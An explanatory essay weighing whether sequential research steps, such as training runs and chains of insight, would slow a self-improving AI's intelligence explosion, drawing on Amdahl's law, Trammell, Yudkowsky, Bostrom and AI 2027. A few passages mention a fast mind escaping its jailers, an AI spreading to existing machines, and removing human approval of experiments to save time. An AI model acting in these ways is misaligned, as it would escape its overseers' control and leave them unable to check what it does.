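# Would research steps that must happen in sequence slow an intelligence explosion?

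## What serial research steps are and why they matter for self-improving AI

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research or do it faster. How far this loop would run depends on, among other things, the supply of computer chips, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and the order in which research has to happen. A serial step is a piece of research that cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. For example, researchers cannot react to an experiment's result before the experiment produces it, or use a model before its training ends. Adding researchers, human or artificial, does not remove serial steps, so they are an obvious candidate for what would slow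 an intelligence explosion.

### The loop of AI improving AI

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he presented as speculative and without a blueprint. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes explicit that this process can repeat, with each AI system creating a successor that is better at creating the next one. Good's passage gives no durations, so while it supports expecting each machine to be better than the last,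 it doesn't show that the improvements would come quickly.

The version discussed today is narrower and more concrete. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes advances in hardware from advances in software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into AI systems. New chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction, while a better algorithm can be used in further research almost immediately, so the paper focuses on an intelligence explosion driven by better software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. In this scenario, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

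AI systems already do some of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026 and by August completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation could give OpenAI alone the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate, which they say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, is based on OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses on an AI research task of up to eight hours.

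The calculation assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be wrong at first. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) where an early system must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of a few thousand people. Forethought expects efficiency gains to make the systems cheaper to run soon afterwards, so the workforce would still become very large, but somewhat later.

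But 20 million is a headcount. It measures how much work could be done in parallel, and much depends on how much of AI research can be done that way. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Serial steps contribute to two of these. They are one reason additional researchers bring diminishing returns, since high-value research can be hard to divide. They also account for all of the friction from slow processes, of which long training runs are the main example. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much those slow processes would hold back progress.

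### More researchers, faster researchers and better researchers

A company with a fixed stock of chips can use an efficiency gain in different ways. It can run more copies of a system, as Forethought assumes when it projects many millions of copies. It can run each copy faster. Or it can run a more capable system, one that makes fewer mistakes and has better research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and at learning from their results. A company would mix all three, but they have quite different effects on a sequence of dependent steps. People arguing about the intelligence explosion often make the mistake of treating them as one quantity called "research effort".

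Running more copies does not shorten the sequence. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory build robots faster or more cheaply (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify a possible improvement, implement it and test it, and they will probably need several rounds of this before the factory does much better. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, but without one they have to complete the rounds one after another.

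Research differs from ordinary production because repeating the same work adds almost nothing. A bakery that doubles its ovens and flour makes twice the bread, but a second research team that does the same work as the first only makes the same discovery again. According to Trammell, more researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and usefully recombine the results.

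A team could try to avoid waiting for each result by running every possible follow-up experiment in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that each result could point to any one of ten follow-ups. Covering the second round in advance would take 10 experiments, the third 100, and the sixth 100,000, nearly all of them useless. With enough chips, the team could save a round or two this way, but it could not run a long chain all at once, because each extra round saved multiplies the number of experiments needed. The team would also have to list the follow-ups beforehand, and often nobody would think of the most useful experiment before seeing the last result.

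Extra researchers cannot remove serial steps, but faster or better researchers could still finish the sequence sooner. A faster researcher shortens every step that consists of thought. A better one may need fewer steps, by skipping experiments whose outcome is predictable or by getting the code right the first time.

### Thinking time and waiting time

In a hypothetical project, a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same data if it met the easiest texts first. She works out what the idea predicts, writes code to reorder the texts, starts a training run on a small model, and waits for it to finish. The results show that the model improved quickly at the start but later lost its lead. This gives her the idea of bringing the easy texts back near the end, and she repeats the same steps to test it.

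With ten machines or ten colleagues, she could have tested ten different orderings in the first round. But she did not have the second idea until she saw the model lose its lead, so she could not have tested it then.

A chain of research steps takes thinking time, which is spent on reasoning and coding, and waiting time, which is spent on an outside process such as a training run or, in other sciences, a laboratory test. Both are serial, because the steps in a line of reasoning build on each other just as experiments in a series do. A hundred colleagues cannot finish one person's train of thought in a hundredth of the time. A faster mind shortens the thinking time but not the training run.

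The training run is also a sequence, made up of many small updates to the model, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Trammell says such experiments have serial depth, meaning they contain computations that must happen one after another, however many machines are available. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs a technical advance, such as faster chips, to shorten any single experiment.

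A machine's speed factor is the number of hours a human would need for a chain of thought, divided by the clock hours the machine needs for the same chain. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a machine with a speed factor of 100 does a working year of sequential thought in 20 hours, and one with a speed factor of 1,000 does it in two. Even a machine with a speed factor of 1 does more sequential thinking in a year than a human colleague, because it can run for all 8,760 hours of the calendar year, which is more than four working years.

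Informal claims about speed are easy to misread without a clearly defined unit. Forethought says that a system able to do a month's worth of thinking each day could significantly speed up later progress. That is a speed factor of 30 if the month includes nights and weekends, but about 7 if it means a working month, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year.

### Amdahl's law

The idea that the slow part of a job limits the gain from speeding up the rest comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against colleagues who expected the next great gains in computing to come from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought engineers might halve it but probably not cut it to a third. What remained would alone limit parallel machines to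 between five and seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. The rest of the work takes the remaining share, 1 − p. As s grows without limit, p/s goes to zero and the total speedup approaches, but never exceeds, 1/(1 − p). In the standard example, which a Saylor Academy course also uses, 95% of a program can run in parallel, so no number of processors can make the whole program more than 20 times faster.

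For a research project, p is the share of time spent thinking and s is the speed factor. If a hypothetical project takes 1,000 hours from first idea to final result, with 600 spent thinking and 400 spent waiting, p is 60%.

| Illustrative case | Thinking (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Total (hours) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 60 | 400 | 460 | about 2.2 |
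| Thinking 100 times faster | 6 | 400 | 406 | about 2.5 |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 0 | 400 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, waits 5 times shorter | 6 | 80 | 86 | about 11.6 |

Thinking a hundred times faster makes the project about two and a half times faster. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. Going from 100 to infinity adds almost nothing, because waiting already accounts for 400 of the remaining 406 hours, so any further gain must come almost entirely from shorter waits. Cutting the waits to a fifth of their length would save a human researcher less than a third of the project's total time, but with the hundredfold gain in thinking speed, it raises the overall speed-up from about 2.5 to about 11.6.

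The ceiling therefore depends on the waiting time, which developers can partly choose. In Forethought's example, if better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient, a company could make the training run three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Forethought acknowledges that it is an open question whether developers could keep doing this round after round.

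The same arithmetic applies to science at large. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that if AI makes 40% of scientific work 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 1.65 times as fast. He calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks keep their proportions. The main weakness of Amdahl's law as a forecast is that it assumes a fixed job. A researcher who could think a hundred times faster might put much more thought into each experiment and run fewer of them.

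In Benjamin Jones's economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. The first two correspond roughly to p and s in Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law has no variable for the strength of bottlenecks because it assumes that the project still needs every hour of the work that did not speed up. Amdahl himself wrote that bottlenecks remain because they are hard to remove, but that engineers had overcome one after another in the past.

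People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about self-improving AI, because they disagree about how large p is, how large s could become and how far the waits would shrink. Some think sequential steps could slow the explosion considerably, because research can absorb only so many workers at once. Trammell supplies the economic case for this view. Others think a machine with a high enough speed factor would do years of sequential thinking in hours and use some of that thinking to shorten or avoid the waits. Ord takes a position between these two. He argues that AI capabilities could grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite, unless the generation time (the clock time needed to go once round the loop) falls rapidly towards zero.

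## The case that sequential steps will slow the explosion

Long before AI systems did their own research, sceptics argued that intelligence does not remove the need to run experiments. The early versions are vague about how much slower this would make an explosion. Trammell's version, from July 2026, is more exact, because it states the conditions under which the constraint would slow an explosion, prevent one or make no difference.

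### Intelligence without experiments

*Thinkism* (2008), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, is named for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve a problem just by thinking about it. Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, learns to design artificial proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology within days. He thought smarter-than-human machines were probably possible, but he rejected the timetable. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age from the existing literature alone. Someone would have to do experiments, and a cell's metabolism cannot be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but researchers still have to check them against the real process, and those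 checks can go no faster than the process itself.

Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and denied only that the results would be instant. That is consistent with ten years of progress in one year. His examples also come from biology and physics, whereas an experiment in AI research is usually a computation. Natural processes don't set how long a computation takes, and engineers can shorten it with better chips or code, so his argument applies to AI only to the extent that these computations are hard to shorten.

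The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more general argument. He agrees that systems can improve themselves, but he expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He imagines a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would limit its top speed, and in a vacuum some other limit would take over. Chollet had published an essay on this argument by December 2017, when Boaz Barak (2017) discussed it in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Chollet also gave a version in an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*.

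Chollet's main evidence is science, which produces computers and the internet and then uses them to do more science. He says science consumes exponentially growing resources but makes only linear progress. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of discoveries from the past century or more, and the ratings showed no upward trend. Chollet calls his conclusion an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

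The history of science is weaker evidence here than it looks, because science grew by adding people who all think at human speed. We can learn from it what more researchers do, but very little about what faster ones would do. Chollet also suggests that society adjusts its spending on research to keep progress roughly linear. If he is right, the steady output partly reflects what people chose to invest, and we can't infer from it what a sudden thousandfold increase would do. Some of the friction he describes is also specific to humans, such as the years a newcomer to quantum mechanics spends learning what others already know. Still, *Lossy self-improvement*, a recent piece in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to their own development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

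The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) quantifies the bottleneck argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest component allows, so if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of its processes but not the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law with p = 90%, assuming the processes take equal time. For hardware, Thorstad points to mining, factory construction and power generation, which he doesn't expect to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. For software, he suggests that algorithms may already be close to the best achievable, which would leave little to speed up.

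The hardware examples do not apply to a software-driven intelligence explosion, which does not depend on new chips. A tenfold ceiling does not rule out such an explosion either, since it would allow five years of progress in six months. Thorstad writes that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth and later, in his summary, that one could halt an explosion. His arithmetic supports only the first claim. But he is arguing against a stronger hypothesis than the one at issue here. That hypothesis holds that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A tenfold ceiling is much more damaging to it, because developers would have to remove one bottleneck after another to sustain the growth.

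### A ceiling on useful researchers

Standard growth models already include one kind of drag. Ideas get harder to find, and society compensates by putting more resources into finding them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model of this type, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

S^λ / A^β

where S is the number of effective researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help at any given moment. The paper sets λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, so the model does allow for diminishing returns. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows steadily at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which is the rate the paper assumes for the economy before AI takes over research.

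But λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor of 1.7, so with enough of them, progress could be arbitrarily fast. If λ is 3/4, about two million times as many researchers would make a year's normal progress in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible, for the reason his robot factory illustrates.

The assumption that λ is fixed matters because forecasts apply these models far outside past experience. For an economy with a rapidly growing AI research workforce, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one decade could bring more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. The paper itself raises the possibility that researchers would first split up the tasks that are easiest to divide, so that each further addition to the workforce helps less than a fixed λ implies.

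Trammell adds a missing input he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many people or machines divide up a piece of research. Examples include the factory simulator and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw supply of research effort and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb.

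Suppose a company has the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, but can find separate, useful work for only 50,000 of them. Its effective workforce is 50,000. An algorithm that halves the computing power each researcher needs would double the headcount to 40 million, but the extra researchers would not speed up progress. To go faster, the company would have to find separate, useful work for more than 50,000 researchers, and learning how to do that also takes research.

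What happens to an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in effective research inputs | The standard models' result survives |
| Faster than the technological frontier advances, but slower than research inputs grow | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
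| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

In the slower explosion, the number of researchers the company could usefully employ would grow from 50,000 to 100,000 and then 200,000, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The total number it could run would grow even faster, so most of the extra copies would be redundant. Even so, the number of useful researchers would rise faster than ideas got harder to find. In the case without an explosion, it would only keep pace.

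Forecasters have compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew, and Forethought cites such comparisons as evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In Trammell's model, slow past improvement would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but fast past improvement would no longer be enough to predict one. He thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back past progress more than an inability to use them all at once did. If so, past data come mostly from below the ceiling and can't be used to locate it.

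In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), the economists Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors, and find that this leads to a singularity within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if automation of further tasks advances fast enough. That is a good answer when the bottleneck is work that humans still do, but Trammell's ceiling would remain even after AI did every task.

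Trammell has not shown, and does not claim to have shown, that research would hit the ceiling. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He says limits on parallel work need not prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion, and that hardly anyone has studied how tight those limits are.

Trammell also names ways for AI to speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could develop better research taste far more quickly than people do, and they would presumably not leave to found competitors. Developers could also make them think more differently from one another than the members of a human team do, although today's copies are much too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Faster thinking is not among his examples, but it would also help without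 adding researchers.

### What stops AI researchers from doing everything at once

However many chips a company has, it must still choose what to try, because it could never run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell illustrates this with the extreme case of trying every possible model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Merely storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

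He identifies two bottlenecks in realistic research. One is the serial depth of experiments, which extra chips cannot reduce. The other is coordinating many researchers. A million AIs are useful only if they can come up with a million distinct research plans, spread out sensibly over promising directions, learn from one another's results and combine them.

Human organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Trammell thinks AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate. A new copy can start with all the knowledge of the old one, without years of education or a period of settling in, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs. He expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together.

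A one-time jump postpones the problem, because if the AI workforce keeps growing, it could reach the new ceiling too. Progress would then depend on how fast coordination methods improve. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about experiments. Coordination is largely reading, writing and deciding, which faster-thinking AIs could do more quickly, whereas a training run takes just as long however fast the researchers think.

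### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. His example is making NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, train more efficiently. Beyond some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work or make coordination harder. Researchers could then improve the agents' tools for working together and see whether groups can grow larger before this happens.

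Progress on NanoGPT will slow down anyway as the agents use up the easy improvements, and Trammell stresses that the experiment has to separate this effect from the progress lost by working in parallel. One way to do this would be to keep the total effort constant. Suppose 10 agents work for 10 weeks and 100 agents work for one week, all starting from the same code. Both groups put in 100 agent-weeks and have the same improvements left to find, so if the smaller group gets further, the gap measures how much progress was lost by working in parallel.

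His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests examining the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each works just as well without the others, different teams could have found them at the same time. If many help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code tried to reduce the number of training steps NanoGPT needs to reach a target. These steps happen one after another. In about 10,000 runs, which used about 14,000 hours of chip time, the agents reduced the number to 2,930, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990. That is a modest gain for 10,000 runs, although people had already worked hard on the same problem. To learn how much adding agents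 can help, someone would have to repeat the exercise with different numbers of agents and compare their progress.

METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, has estimated that each further 1% improvement on NanoGPT takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. That sum could pay one engineer for several days or several engineers for one day, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them. The difference doesn't affect METR's aim, which is to find the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI agents, but it matters a great deal for Trammell's question.

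### Chains of new insights

Jacky Liang argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (March 2026) that research might still be slow even with instant experiments and perfect coordination, because the ideas have to come in order. Each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the previous one, so adding agents does not shorten the sequence.

The formal model in the paper is about something narrower, namely how much human effort it takes to direct AI agents. It treats a task as E separate decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, which means that the agent cannot reliably predict what the human wants. The human has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces. Liang assumes that each kind of effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, which gives

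human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing. A better agent makes the bracket smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. The effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms fall to zero. The model makes five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a limited amount of instruction.
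- A decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output. Automatic tests or formal proofs could remove most of this.
- The human knows what they want and the agent carries it out. An AI that pursues goals of its own is outside the model.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task. Liang thinks this assumption is the most likely to fail, and if the novel share shrank quickly enough as the agent learned, the effort of specifying decisions would grow far more slowly than the task.

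Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions with weaker and stronger agents. In every case, human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the length of the task. It was almost bound to, because each simulated decision adds the same amount of effort on average. The simulations therefore illustrate the model rather than test it, and Liang says they do not "prove" it.

The paper also cites real studies, including a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being highly novel to the AI, but offers no separate measure of novelty. The trial also used tools from 2025, and it tested people working with AI, so it is not evidence about AI doing research by itself.

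Liang applies this model to scientific progress by assuming that about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is generating insights in sequence. Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up to about tenfold. Liang notes that this agrees with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. But the agreement is weak evidence for the limit, because the 10% is an assumption, and a share of 1% would have given a limit of a hundredfold.

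Applying the model to self-improving AI is a further stretch. Liang reinterprets "human effort" as the serial thinking of the AI system or its human overseer, and concludes that generating insights is fundamentally serial. The equation does not support this. An AI that chooses its own research direction has no human intentions to guess, which is what ν measured. The model also assumes that decisions are roughly independent, so different people could make them at the same time. Liang's extension of the model to teams divides this work among the members, and only coordination overhead limits how large a team should be. The claim about insights therefore depends on the simpler argument that later ideas build on earlier ones.

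That argument has force, but how much extra agents help depends on how insights come about. Suppose each insight comes by luck, and one researcher would need 100 days on average to have it. With a hundred researchers thinking independently, the first would have it after about one day on average. They would still have to find the insights in order, but each would come much sooner. If instead every researcher has to work through the same 100 days of reasoning, a hundred of them finish no earlier than one. Research presumably involves some of both. Where luck matters, adding copies of one AI system would help less than adding independent people, since the copies tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things.

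Liang accepts that none of this rules out rapid progress. An AI system with a speed factor of 100 could produce in a few days the sequential insights that take a human researcher a year. It would still go through the same number of steps, so progress would look sudden to people but be slow relative to the system's speed of thought. The few days cover only the thinking, not any training runs that the insights depend on.

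## The case that a much faster thinker shortens these steps to hours

The main reply to the sceptics is that research steps have to happen in order but don't have to take long. A line of reasoning can take a person months, partly because neurons are slow and people sleep. A machine doing the same reasoning on fast hardware might finish in hours. The idea is much older than today's AI systems, and most of its early advocates imagined something like a human mind running faster.

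### From fast minds to speed superintelligence

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argues that animals often adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection allows, because each solution has to be tested in the world. People can try solutions in their heads first, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such trials at much higher speeds to leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

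Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better one. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does, and had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of his own time. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and said "strong superhumanity" would take a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He also thought a merely fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times human speed it could still do more than 50,000 years of thinking in three weeks.

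Extra speed shortens a chain of research only if the machine would eventually have completed it at human speed. A dog's mind could not do the research however fast it ran, and an AI system that lacks the judgement to choose good experiments would still choose bad ones if it ran 1,000 times faster.

An intellect that can do what a human intellect does, but much faster, is usually called a "speed superintelligence", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces his simplest example, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, the simulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

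Bostrom seems to be counting calendar years. Eight hours at a million times human speed come to about 900 calendar years, or 4,000 working years. More importantly, his examples consist almost entirely of thinking time. A simulated brain could write a thesis in pure mathematics in an afternoon, but for a thesis in cell biology it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argues from physics that thinking could run at least a million times faster than it does in the brain without any exotic hardware, as long as it doesn't have to wait for the outside world. At a million times the speed, a mind would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He points out that neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, and that their signals travel at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth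 of the speed of light. Each operation in the brain also gives off roughly a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires.

This argument is about what physics permits. We can't use it to predict how fast the first capable AI systems will be, because engineers don't build them by speeding up brains. Yudkowsky himself could not rule out that an advanced AI would start out slow, like the early system in Forethought's example, while already using a large share of the available computing power.

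### How long the steps take, from outside and inside

The case for fast thinkers doesn't depend on a millionfold speedup, because much smaller speedups would also shorten the time a chain of thought takes. The table assumes a machine that works around the clock.

| Speed factor | Clock time for a working year of sequential thought | Thought that fits into a 12-hour experiment | Thought that fits into a three-month training run |
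|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 hours | 12 hours | about 1.1 working years |
| 10 | 200 hours | about 3 working weeks | about 11 working years |
| 100 | 20 hours | about 7 working months | about 110 working years |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 6 working years | about 1,100 working years |

A machine with a speed factor of 100 that is given a problem on Monday morning could return a working year of reasoning by Tuesday morning. It would still have to go through every step a person would, including the false starts, and finish each one before starting the next.

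A three-month training run takes three months however fast the researcher thinks. While waiting for it, a person has time for about one more project, but a machine with a speed factor of 100 has time for about 110 working years of thought, nearly three human careers, before it learns whether its idea worked.

Bostrom uses a friend's falling teacup to illustrate such a wait, which faster thinking can't shorten. In his example, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could watch the cup fall for several hours, and meanwhile order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A one-metre fall takes a little under half a second, so the wait would be closer to an hour and a quarter.

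People can also cause delays. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) points out that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its pace. If a company requires a person to approve each large experiment, and that person answers the next morning, a machine with a speed factor of 1,000 has about six working years to think while it waits. Unlike the wait for a training run, the company could remove this delay by dropping the approval, but it would lose a check on what the machine is doing.

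### Speed compared with what?

A speedup matters only if it doesn't apply to everything equally. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If the computer runs the minds and their surroundings faster by the same factor, the inhabitants can't tell, because their thoughts and the events around them keep the same relative pace. Hutter writes that without an external clock there is "no net effect at all". If the inhabitants could see the outside world, they would see it slow down.

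He then separates two other cases. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to reason about it. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets few new ones. Hutter expects the extra thought to lead to better decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. So the 110 working years of thought during a training run may be worth far less than 110 years of ordinary research, in which new results keep arriving. The first few years might produce a much better plan for the next experiment, but it is hard to say what the last fifty would add.

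AI research can resemble either of Hutter's main cases, because the researcher and the experiment both run on chips. Suppose new hardware makes an AI researcher and its training runs ten times faster. The earlier hypothetical project, with its 600 hours of thinking and 400 of waiting, then takes 100 hours instead of 1,000. The researcher would notice no change in the rhythm of its work, but people outside would see projects finish ten times as quickly. If only the thinking becomes ten times faster, the same project takes 460 hours. The outside view matters for an intelligence explosion because the explosion is measured in calendar time, so speeding up both thinking and experiments is far more valuable than speeding up thinking alone.

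People who expect a software-driven explosion can't easily cite Hutter for support, because he thought an intelligence explosion would be implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing resources, even if its algorithms improved. But he gives little argument for this, and his simulated society differs greatly from a company that trains new models.

### Why speed is worth more than numbers

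Yudkowsky argues in his paper that a faster researcher should be worth more than extra researchers of the same quality. He treats time, meaning the ability of events to happen one after another, as an economic resource. The twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He notes that Intel did not double its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expected its largest future gains to come from discoveries that had to wait for current ones.

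A processor that is ten times as fast can do the work of ten slower ones by running their tasks in turn, but the ten slower ones can't always do the work of the fast one, because some tasks can't be divided. Similarly, a hundred researchers working independently would reach a lucky insight much sooner than one would, but they couldn't speed up a chain of reasoning whose steps must be done in order. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast would reach the insight or finish the reasoning in about a hundredth of the time.

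This comparison assumes equal quality and leaves out variety. A hundred people with different backgrounds may try things that one fast mind would never think of, just as Trammell's Einstein benefits from a Bohr. But thinking faster shortens a chain of dependent thoughts, which adding people cannot do. It also avoids Trammell's ceiling on the number of useful researchers, because speeding up one researcher doesn't require finding separate work for more of them.

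Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast instruments. Doubling the speed of all human astronomers, he writes, might only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Particle physicists are in a similar position, because accelerators are slow and expensive to build. Greater speed would help most in theoretical mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on how fast people think.

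He believes most fields are closer to mathematics than to astronomy. His evidence is that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep. If the instruments were the main constraint, someone would keep them running, as observatories and particle accelerators do.

That is a clever test, but its result is less encouraging for AI. Training runs continue through the night, and companies have good reason to keep expensive chips busy. By this standard, AI research looks more like astronomy than ordinary laboratory work does. The test also describes institutions staffed by people. A laboratory that now waits mainly for its researchers to think could wait mainly for its equipment once the thinking became a hundred times faster.

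Yudkowsky expects investment to shift to whichever step is slowest. Nobody has had much reason to build very fast instruments for slow human brains, but that would change if AI thought much faster. He adds that building new instruments takes far longer than rewriting an algorithm, so the delay could still hold a fast AI back. As a teenager he asked what would happen once computers did the research that makes computers faster, a version of an argument that goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. By 2013 he no longer expected new chips to matter much, because he thought an AI would prefer to avoid the wait for a factory by improving its algorithms or spreading to existing machines.

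### The AI 2027 dispute

A dispute about *AI 2027* shows how far the case for speed can go. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published this scenario and its supporting forecasts in April 2025. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next through better software, then how much AI would speed up that work. The software engineer Steve Newman sets out their median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025).

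| Level of AI | Speed-up of AI research at this level | Human-only time to the next level | Time at this speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | about 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | about 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | about 5 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The times in the last column come from dividing the years of human research by each speed-up, which is held constant until the next level. They would be shorter if research accelerated along the way. Even so, about 117 years of human research would take less than two years. The speed-ups measure the rate of progress, which depends on the number and quality of AI researchers as well as how fast they think, so a 250-fold speed-up doesn't require a machine to think 250 times faster than a person.

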